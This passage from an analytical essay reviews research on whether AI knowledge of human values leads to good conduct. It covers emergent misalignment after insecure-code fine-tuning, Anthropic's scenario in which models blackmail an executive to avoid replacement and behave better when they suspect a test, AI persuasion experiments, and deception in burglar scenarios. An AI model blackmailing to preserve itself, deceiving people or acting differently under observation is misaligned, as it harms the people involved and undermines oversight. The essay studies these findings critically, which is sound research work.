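On familiar experiments, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one case. Llama had almost matched the specialised models before the extra training, so learning mainly from text had already given it a good deal of information about how people choose. The new tests somewhat resembled the training data, which included gambling tasks with more than three options, though none with exactly three. Centaur also predicted choices well in a study of moral decisions and in economic games that were absent from its training.

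One experiment came close to testing whether Centaur can read other minds. In a set of games, players had to predict the moves of either a person or an artificial agent whose moves had matching statistics. Centaur was right about people 64 per cent of the time and about the artificial agent only 35 per cent of the time. Human players had also predicted people better than the agent.

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards the unified theory of the mind that Newell wanted. They also found that its internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises inferring a shared mechanism from matching behaviour. The criticism seems right to me. Two systems that keep track of the same rewards and past choices will have some internal patterns in common even if they use that information very differently, so the brain-scan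 result isn't enough to show that Centaur and people share a mechanism.

Centaur understands people the way a good card player understands an opponent, which is all that M1, the first premise of the machine's argument, requires. It supports the builders' argument much less, because scientists who want to know how people think must now also explain a model with 70 billion parameters.

Centaur's training rewarded only accurate predictions of human responses, not good treatment of people. In an economic game, correctly predicting a betrayal counted as much as correctly predicting a fair split. If someone had Centaur play by acting out its own predictions, it would probably be about as fair as the participants whose responses it was trained on.

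### What GPT-4 changed

People who worry about AI had already begun arguing about moral knowledge in language models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger more optimistic. All three worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

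Barnett had in mind some of MIRI's older examples. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother, who is trapped in a burning building, to be further from its centre, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares blamed the flood partly on the broom's goal, which left out other things Mickey cared about.

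According to Barnett, these examples concern a problem between understanding values and acting on them. An AI might understand what people value but lie about it or stay silent, and then nobody could use its understanding to write a goal for another machine. When anyone asked GPT-4 whether an outcome was good, its answers were about as reliable as an ordinary person's. Barnett thought developers could soon use such a model as an adequate "human value function". He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

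Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. The complexity of wishes mattered to him because all of it has to get into what the AI *prefers*, which is much harder than getting it into what the AI predicts. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. They would be useful if the machine could work, but they are no reason to expect that it will.

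Soares doubted that answering moral questions showed that a model could identify a goal that stays good when something far smarter than people pursues it. Knowing to call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, for example, does not show this. He thought the best approach was probably to have the machine pursue whatever careful people would want after reflection. But if the machine relied on a language model's imitation of those people, small errors in how the imitation reflected could grow into large differences in what it chose.

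In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Bensinger asked how, specifically, good language ability would leave humanity better placed to control a superintelligence eight years later. Someone suggested making AI systems think in written language that people can read. Bensinger replied that MIRI had supported such research, but that a promising line of research is not the same as a solution to a major part of the problem.

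Barnett was right that something had changed. Bensinger had acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to have such language ability so early, before it could match people at science in general. Because it came early, developers can shape a model's behaviour after it has learned what people mean. A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording but stood by his main point. He wrote that around 2015, people expected an AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user intends.

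Another commenter explained why the gain is smaller than it looks. As a model learns more about the world, every goal that refers to the world becomes easier to specify, including the bad ones. As a toy example, suppose that training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit needed to describe a goal makes it half as likely. With little knowledge, a good goal takes 1,000 bits to describe and a bad one that looks the same in training takes 990. With much more knowledge, the good goal takes 20 bits and the bad one takes 10. The good goal's description is now 50 times shorter, but the bad goal is still 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely. Knowledge improves the good goal's odds only if it reduces the difference in length between the two descriptions, and nobody has measured that difference for real goals.

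Several people in the thread also questioned the idea that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences without having any. One asked what evidence about a model's inner workings could justify confidence in that claim. Vojta Kovarik, who shared MIRI's reading of the history, was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences. But he worried about whether a powerful system would care *robustly*, in unfamiliar situations and under much more pressure to get results. Researchers can answer part of that question by experimenting on models, but not by arguing about old essays.

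### One bad habit and its effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, further on code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's (2026) summary of the version of the study published in Nature, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, which the original rarely did, and also gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, where the original gave none. It said that AI should enslave humanity when asked for philosophical thoughts, and it sometimes gave violent advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment* and also found it in a model from Alibaba.

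The 20 per cent figure applies to questions the researchers selected, so it isn't the rate at which an ordinary user would see such answers. But the comparison with the original model is informative, because both models had learned about people from the same text. A few thousand examples of bad code would not have taught the second model anything new about whether enslaving people is wrong.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user in the training examples said the insecure code was for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same kind of code but didn't become broadly misaligned. The broad misalignment in the main experiment apparently came from learning something about the sort of assistant that would give faulty code to an unsuspecting user.

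Many researchers explain emergent misalignment with the *persona selection model*. A language model learns to imitate all the characters in human writing, including saints, swindlers and film villains, and later training selects one character and refines it. On this account, knowledge of people makes emergent misalignment possible, because a model that had learned nothing about villains could hardly generalise from bad code to calling for humanity's enslavement.

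Follow-up studies broadly support this account but complicate it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment varies across questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training can help to predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards, which suggests that the training draws on existing tendencies. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that selection explains only part of the effect. It proposes that narrow training on harmful material also damages the mechanisms a model uses to keep characters distinct and coherent. If so, the retrained model has lost some of its knowledge of people as well as its good conduct, and the two are not quite as separable as the original result suggests.

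Researchers can partly check what a misaligned model has retained about human values by asking it about itself. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared how harmful models were with how misaligned they rated themselves. The misaligned models' self-ratings partly reflected their misalignment, and the ratings shifted when further training made the models behave better. A model that can rate itself as misaligned has evidently retained some information about what counts as good behavior.

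Not every misaligned model describes itself accurately, though. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) retrained one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six different sets of harmful data. After training on some sets, the model called itself the misaligned AI and endorsed its own harmful answers. After training on others, it did harm at high rates but described itself as aligned and rejected its harmful answers when shown them, so it could apparently still recognise harmful text as bad while producing it. This poses a problem for M2 and for anyone who hopes to check an AI's values by asking it.

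### Blackmail in an invented company

Betley and colleagues made a model behave badly by training it to. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in June 2025 that ordinary commercial models could also do harm if the situation gave them a motive. Its researchers placed models from several developers in invented companies, gave them a goal and access to email, and then introduced an obstacle to the goal.

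In the best-known scenario, the model reads emails showing that an executive plans to replace it with another system that afternoon and is having an affair. Nobody tells it to use this information. In the version with both a threat of replacement and a conflict over goals, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the message anyway.

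*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a version of Anthropic's account in its study materials. According to that version, the behaviour came from strategic reasoning rather than confusion, and models from every major provider tested showed some willingness to do harm. Words such as "willingness" go beyond the evidence, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced the action. But the reasoning still shows that the relevant moral knowledge was available when the model acted.

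The scenario is highly artificial. The compromising secret appears right beside the threat, and the model has only a few hours to respond and few other ways to prevent its replacement. A model trained on many thrillers might be continuing a familiar plot. In a further test, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model attempted blackmail in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that it believed the scenario, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The model may behave better when it suspects that someone is watching, in which case tests understate the danger. Alternatively, whatever made it doubt the scenario in some runs may also have made it more cautious. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the researchers didn't control whether the model believed the scenario in each run.

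For these reasons, the 96 per cent figure is almost no evidence of how often an AI would blackmail a real employer. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in actual use, though that does not show how later, more capable systems will behave. However, the objection that the scenario was unrealistic does little to defend M2. If understanding values guaranteed acting on them, a model that understood them would act on them even in an improbable situation. An internalist could dismiss the model's moral judgement as insincere, but the model would still have blackmailed the executive.

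### Out-arguing the experts

An AI can also use its skill with human minds to pursue a goal unrelated to the listener's interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of AI and human persuaders. Its four experiments, with nearly 7,000 people, compared six models from four companies with increasingly strong human persuaders.

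In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
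|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers tried to give the human debaters every advantage. They let them choose the proposals, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters then trained for another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The training narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, measured within each experiment. No individual human did reliably better than the AI's average.

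The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, this number predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were poor at noticing false claims, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation with their sense that the other party had made things up.

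So the study is weaker evidence of deep insight into people than its headline suggests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports conflicting findings on whether tailoring a message to an individual makes it more persuasive, but more consistent evidence that including many facts does. An AI may be able to out-persuade a debating champion without understanding the listener any better than the champion does.

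The study shows more clearly that the same kind of persuasive skill can serve different goals. The AI had no stake in the policies it debated. It argued for the positions it was given, which the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children from participants who could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7. A fraudster could have told it to raise money for a different cause. Some models might have refused, but that would depend on how their developers had trained them to respond to fraud, and they would be just as able to persuade.

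These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months after the first. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. A friend or a doorstep canvasser might do better than the humans did here.

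### How knowledge helps with training

These experiments concentrate on failures, but GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the selected questions before Betley and colleagues retrained it. Models that learn from human text and then receive ordinary safety training usually do what people mean and refuse to do serious harm, which is the observation Barnett started from. Any account of how knowing human values relates to acting on them has to explain this good behavior as well as the blackmail.

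Part of the explanation may be that knowledge of people makes good conduct easier to teach. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports an experiment that mirrors emergent misalignment. The researchers took a "helpful-only" model, one trained to assist with requests but not to refuse harmful ones, and gave it safety training on just two subjects, harassment and illegal activity. The model became safer across a broad range of other subjects, including ones the researchers had filtered out of the training data.

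This model seems to have learned something more like a character than two separate rules. It could do so because it had already learned from human writing what such characters are like. A system with no concept of a decent person would probably have learned the two rules separately. Developers therefore don't have to anticipate every situation. Having to do so was a large part of what made the genie and the broom seem so hopeless.

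The two retraining experiments also help separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of training. The helpful-only model behaved worse before its safety training than after it, though it presumably knew as much about harassment all along. GPT-4o behaved worse after it was trained on insecure code, even though, at least at first, it still knew as much about right and wrong. In both cases, the later training changed how the model behaved. The models' knowledge helps explain why a small amount of that training had such wide effects, and it amplified the effects of the insecure code as readily as those of the safety training.

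A developer who wants a model to have a good character still has to choose which character to train. The same study trained models on different constitutions, written sets of principles for an AI to follow, and tested whether each model behaved as one would expect from its constitution. Some characters carried over to new situations considerably better than others. Admirable principles can therefore be a poor choice for training if the model doesn't reliably apply them to cases its developers didn't include.

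## What knowledge of human cognition adds short of a guarantee

A language model's knowledge of people makes good conduct easier to teach, but it doesn't make the model good. Developers' knowledge of human minds might help in the same partial way. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case that it would. The paper evaluates eight ways of borrowing from the brain, most of which serve one of three aims: robustness, which means that an AI copes with unexpected inputs; specification, which means that it does what people mean and not just what they say; and assurance, which means that people can check whether it works as intended.

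Mineault and colleagues would copy particular abilities of the brain rather than the whole brain. People wage war and favour their own group, and even a copy of Gandhi might turn out differently if it had different experiences. Copying particular abilities doesn't depend on B3, the premise that anything that thinks as people do wants what people want, because nobody expects a copied visual system to want anything.

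### Seeing as people do

Adding noise too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave. Someone could use such an image, known as an adversarial example, to mislead an AI. According to The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, larger datasets and more computing power don't solve the problem. The best defence is adversarial training, in which a network is trained on altered images with the correct labels. But the most robust networks on two standard sets of small images needed about as much computing power as GPT-3.5, and still did worse than people.

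Since animals aren't fooled in this way, researchers have tried training networks to match the activity of animals' visual neurons while learning to classify images. The roadmap lists four such studies, all of which report improvements. In one, which used recordings from about 8,000 neurons in mice, accuracy on noisy images rose by 22.5 per cent. But most of this research compares the new networks with ordinary ones that have no defence.

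Mineault and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in simulation. They used a robust artificial network in place of the brain and trained student networks on a simple artificial dataset. The results below are for the smallest training set.

| How the student learned | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| From labels only | 45% |
| From labels and the robust network's internal activity | 62% |
| By adversarial training | 68% |

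Combining the last two methods improved on adversarial training by at most one percentage point, and engineers could get the same gain by roughly doubling the computing power. In another simulation, the benefit of copying internal activity shrank and then disappeared as the researchers added noise to that activity, and real brain recordings are noisy too. Mineault and colleagues conclude that brain data offers only a narrow direct route to robustness, though they hope the brain's principles will inspire better methods.

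Success would give some support to B5, the premise that an AI stays good in circumstances unlike any person's, because an AI that recognises what is in front of it is less likely to do harm by mistake. But recognising things accurately helps an AI pursue any goal, whether it is guiding a rescue robot to survivors or a weapon to its target.

### Grasping what an instruction means

People can usually follow an ambiguous request because they share many assumptions with whoever made it. Mineault and colleagues suggest finding tasks at which people greatly outperform AI, recording how people do them, and training AI on the recordings. They take a large gap as a sign that people have useful built-in assumptions the AI lacks.

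One of the roadmap's examples in 2024 was ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on coloured grids that people solved better than language models. Models have since become much better at these puzzles, apparently without the programme of cognitive research that the roadmap proposed. Gaps between models and people are therefore an unreliable guide to what AI needs to borrow from people.

Another method is to ask people how similar images are, then train a vision model to organise images in the same way. The roadmap reports that such models learn better from a few examples and perform better on unfamiliar images. Researchers have also trained speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories, which improved the models' performance on language tasks.

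These methods support M1, the premise that a capable AI will understand what people value. Few people doubt M1 for very capable systems, but an AI that understands people earlier, or from fewer examples, might do less damage while it learns.

### Learning values with fewer mistakes

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this possibility. They imagine a household robot that steals some candy and is scolded by its owner. The robot should infer that stealing other things is wrong too. If it doesn't see what the thefts have in common, it may have to commit each one to learn not to.

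In the simplest case of their mathematical model, the robot has learned the score of one action and uses it to predict the score of another:

predicted score = similarity of the two actions × known score

Suppose the robot has a score for stealing candy and is considering stealing a bicycle.

| Similarity, as the robot sees it | Owner's score for stealing candy | Predicted score for stealing a bicycle |
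|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (humanlike) | −2 | −1.6 |
| 0.1 (not humanlike) | −2 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 (humanlike) | +2 | +1.6 |

The first robot expects a serious penalty for stealing a bicycle, and the second expects hardly any. The third belongs to a thief who praised it for stealing the candy, so it learns to steal bicycles as readily as the first learns not to. Humanlike concepts make it easier for a robot to learn its teacher's values, whether those values are good or bad.

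With more examples, and under some simplifying assumptions, the robot's errors grow as its sense of similarity differs more from its owner's. Mistakes about how new actions resemble familiar ones matter more than equally large mistakes about how familiar actions resemble each other.

Wynn and colleagues collected people's ratings of short descriptions of actions, along with similarity judgements from people and several language models. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent chose from 10 actions drawn at random from a set of 50 and received a noisy score based on people's ratings. Each agent's similarity judgements were fixed, so it could learn only how good the actions were. Agents with more humanlike similarity judgements learned faster, chose fewer bad actions and did better on actions they hadn't seen. This was true for ten kinds of values, including honesty and fairness.

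A correlation across language models can't fully show that humanlike concepts caused the improvement, because the more humanlike models may also have been better in other ways. Choosing from a list of sentences is also much simpler than acting in someone's home. Wynn and colleagues call humanlike concepts "helpful (although not sufficient)". The experiment also doesn't test M2, the premise that whoever understands values is moved by them, because the agents were already built to seek high scores from people.

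A more recent theoretical paper, *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), argues that before developers train an AI on values, they should make sure it represents situations in a way that is compatible with how people do. Otherwise they would be training it on labels it can't properly process. The paper accepts that current training methods work where this compatibility already exists. Language models may have acquired much of it from human writing. If so, the advice matters most for systems that learn in other ways.

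### Overlap between self and other

Sutskever suggested that people care about others because they model others with the same circuits they use to model themselves. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to produce something similar in language models. They cite findings that extreme altruists have more overlap between their representations of themselves and others in a brain region involved in empathy, and that people with psychopathic traits have less overlap in their responses to pain.

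Their method uses pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal the object and the model has to suggest a room to him. The researchers measure how much the model's internal activity differs between the two prompts, then adjust the model to reduce the difference, without giving it any honest answers to copy.

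The test scenario puts the model in a house with a burglar named Bob. Both want to steal the more expensive of two objects, but only the model is told which room holds it. Bob asks where it is, and sending him to the wrong room counts as deception. The researchers also tested the trained models on a treasure hunt scenario, in which all three had deceived Bob almost every time before training.

| Model | Deceptive answers before training | With a request to be honest | After overlap training | Treasure hunt, after training |
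|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

The two larger models weren't simply confused, since guessing would have produced deceptive answers about half the time. They could also still tell what Bob believed. When a separate test asked where he thought an object was, Gemma was always right and CalmeRys was right 95 per cent of the time. Both lost a little general ability, and CalmeRys's score on a standard conversation test fell from 8.96 to 8.5. Carauleanu and colleagues also report less deception in a simple simulation where one agent could lure another into a trap.

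These are large effects, but they may not come from anything like empathy. The training prompts closely resemble the main test. If a model would direct itself to the expensive object and now processes Bob's question in the same way, it will direct Bob there too, whether or not it cares about him. Helping a burglar find the valuables is also not obviously good conduct. The evidence that overlap caused the change is weaker for Gemma, because the researchers found no significant change in the layers they first examined and then looked at others. Asking a model to be honest is also a weak baseline, and training it directly on honest answers would be a stronger one.

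One question about a room also can't capture everything that makes a conversation deceptive. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares several measures of deception with people's ratings of dialogues. The number of falsehoods correlated with the ratings at 0.61, while a measure based on the listener's mistaken beliefs correlated at 0.79. A speaker can mislead someone without saying anything false. The paper's remedy is reinforcement learning over whole conversations, which doesn't depend on self-other overlap.

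Overlap training somewhat supports the idea that how a mind represents others affects how it treats them. But it is evidence against the simple form of M2, because the models already understood Bob well enough to deceive him before the training.

### Finding out what the brain rewards

The roadmap also proposes working out the brain's reward functions, so builders could install the useful drives and leave out aggression and the desire for power. This would support the repaired version of the builders' argument, which depends on human social drives.

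One way to look for the brain's objectives is to train artificial networks on different tasks and see which network's activity best predicts brain activity. So far this has not distinguished well between possible objectives. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English predicted brain responses to podcasts equally well, even though the listeners spoke only English and were presumably not translating German. On nine vision datasets, the scores of the networks researchers submitted stayed roughly flat for six years.

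Another way is to measure dopamine neurons, whose responses resemble prediction errors. Rearranging the simple learning rule gives

reward = prediction error + expected reward

If a neuron signals an error of 0.3 when the animal expected a reward of 0.5, the actual reward was 0.8. But to calculate the reward this way, scientists would need to know what the animal expected, and Mineault and colleagues warn that these neurons carry a mixture of signals that changes with the animal's internal state.

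Songbirds show why knowing the innate drives may not be enough. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and then practises. Its dopamine neurons become more active when its own song sounds better than expected and less active when it sounds worse, so its reward signal depends on a standard it learned. If human moral standards work in a similar way, scientists will have to study how people learn them as well as the drives that start the learning.

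Researchers could also infer rewards from behaviour, but this is difficult when people make mistakes. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) adds that representing a person's values with a single reward function loses information about how those values relate. For example, a man might want money only to pay for his daughter's education. A single score for each outcome might show that he likes having money, but not that he would stop caring about it once he had paid the fees.

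Mineault and colleagues hope that humanlike rewards would prevent disasters such as an AI turning the world into paperclips. Many human rewards fade as a drive is satisfied, but a fading reward can still be positive. If each paperclip is worth half as much as the last, an agent that wants nothing else will keep making them. They also note that the reward from food never fades completely, and that the brain may process money through the same pathways. Copying those features of human motivation would not make an AI easy to satisfy.

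### Checking a system from the inside

Neuroscience methods can also help researchers inspect an AI that doesn't resemble a brain. To study a neuron in the visual system, scientists show an animal lines at different angles and record how strongly the neuron responds. AI researchers did much the same with artificial neurons that seemed to detect curves. They then built a similar circuit by hand, and it reproduced their main findings.

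Language models are harder to inspect because most of their artificial neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers now use a technique similar to one from neuroscience to separate a model's activity into patterns that are easier to interpret. They can test an interpretation by strengthening a pattern and observing how the model's behavior changes. When they strengthened a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, a version of Claude kept bringing conversations back to the bridge.

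This research could help people identify an AI that understands their values but pursues something else, which is useful because the premises of the original arguments may be false. It doesn't support any of those premises. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers may already have learned many of neuroscience's lessons. AI researchers can also measure and alter every part of a network, which no neuroscientist can do with a human brain, so future discoveries may mostly flow from AI to neuroscience.

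Ali Minai, an engineer, argues in *Bounded Alignment* that such inspection can provide only indirect and incomplete evidence of alignment. He thinks inspection will probably become infeasible in very large systems that keep learning on their own. Incomplete evidence could still be enough to stop a company from releasing a dangerous system, but finding nothing wrong would not show that a system was safe.

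### Expecting less than full alignment

Minai thinks people should stop expecting full alignment. He defines *bounded alignment* as an agent behaving in ways that are almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. This is roughly what people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

His main argument is that safety and usefulness conflict. A robot caring for people in a nursing home would need to act on its own, solve new problems and keep learning, or it would constantly have to ask for instructions. The same abilities would allow it to deceive, disobey and injure people. This is a good reason to doubt a guarantee. But it shows only that a capable agent could do harm, not that greater ability makes it less well-meaning, just as a skilled nurse's knowledge of how to poison a patient is no reason to suspect her.

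"Almost always acceptable" may also be too low a standard for a machine. An AI that made a million decisions a day, 99.99 per cent of them acceptable, would still make 100 unacceptable ones. That would be tolerable if they were rude remarks, but not if they were fatal doses. We tolerate imperfect people partly because each can do only limited damage, whereas Minai expects there to be millions or billions of AGI agents.

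Minai proposes teaching AI values in stages, as children learn them, so that good behaviour develops along with ability. He compares the usual practice of training a model on a vast amount of data and correcting its behaviour afterwards to civilising an adult who was raised by wolves. The evidence from language models is mixed. Safety training on just two subjects improved one model's behaviour on many others, which suggests that later training can have more than a superficial effect. But training on insecure code damaged another model's behaviour just as broadly. Minai gives no experimental evidence that values learned early would last longer, and he accepts that they might fail under stress, as they can in people.

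Minai would also make AI more like an animal in its architecture and drives, so that people could understand it better. He considers the roadmap's methods compelling in theory but "rather ambitious" for now. But he also believes that any general intelligence needs a drive to preserve itself, and that more specific drives, such as seeking dominance, develop from it. If so, a more natural AI might be easier to understand partly because it had some familiar bad motives.

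### Which part of the brain to study first

Neuroscience could also make AI more dangerous if scientists discover how the brain learns before they discover what makes people kind. Byrnes thinks the details of how the cortex learns would help enormously with building AGI but only slightly with making it safe. He hopes scientists will study the innate drives first and work out those details last, but he acknowledges that almost everyone in computational neuroscience is working on the learning algorithm and that he can't stop them.

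Suppose scientists are 20 years from understanding the learning algorithm and 30 years from understanding the social drives. That would leave a dangerous ten-year period in which developers could build brain-like AI without knowing how to give it good motives. If more funding halved both times, this period would shrink to five years, but it would begin ten years sooner, leaving less time to prepare. If the funding instead sped up only the work on social drives, by ten years, the dangerous period would disappear. This example uses invented numbers, but it illustrates why Byrnes cares about what neuroscientists study as well as how fast they progress.

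Mineault and colleagues agree that research should improve safety without greatly increasing capability. But they think it is very hard to predict which properties of the brain will matter for safety, so they want to study the brain at every level. The Transmitter likewise recommends an "all-of-the-above approach". Better tools for recording and mapping the brain would help research on both drives and learning, which makes it difficult to fund research on only one. Opponents of emulation research would rather forgo some of these tools than take the risk.

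Learning and the drives may also be hard to study separately. The songbird's reward depends on what it has learned, so scientists can't fully explain that reward without studying learning. And if Jilk and his co-authors are right that social drives may be essential for developing intelligence, discoveries about the drives could also speed up the development of capable AI. These points weaken Byrnes's case for a strict order, but there is still reason to give the drives more attention, since far fewer people study them than study learning.

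AI may also advance too quickly for the order to matter much. The roadmap estimates that the number of neurons scientists can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. If AGI develops from language models before neuroscientists understand either the drives or the learning algorithm, neuroscience will have done little to speed it up or to give it good motives.

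Some research on the drives is under way, including the studies of cell types that Chen and Macosko review. One chapter of the roadmap calls for research on drives that many species share, but neither of the roadmap's final lists of recommendations mentions them. The roadmap recommends that funders support coordinated projects over seven years, including better recording devices, virtual animals and a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, which on Byrnes's theory contains none of the innate drives.
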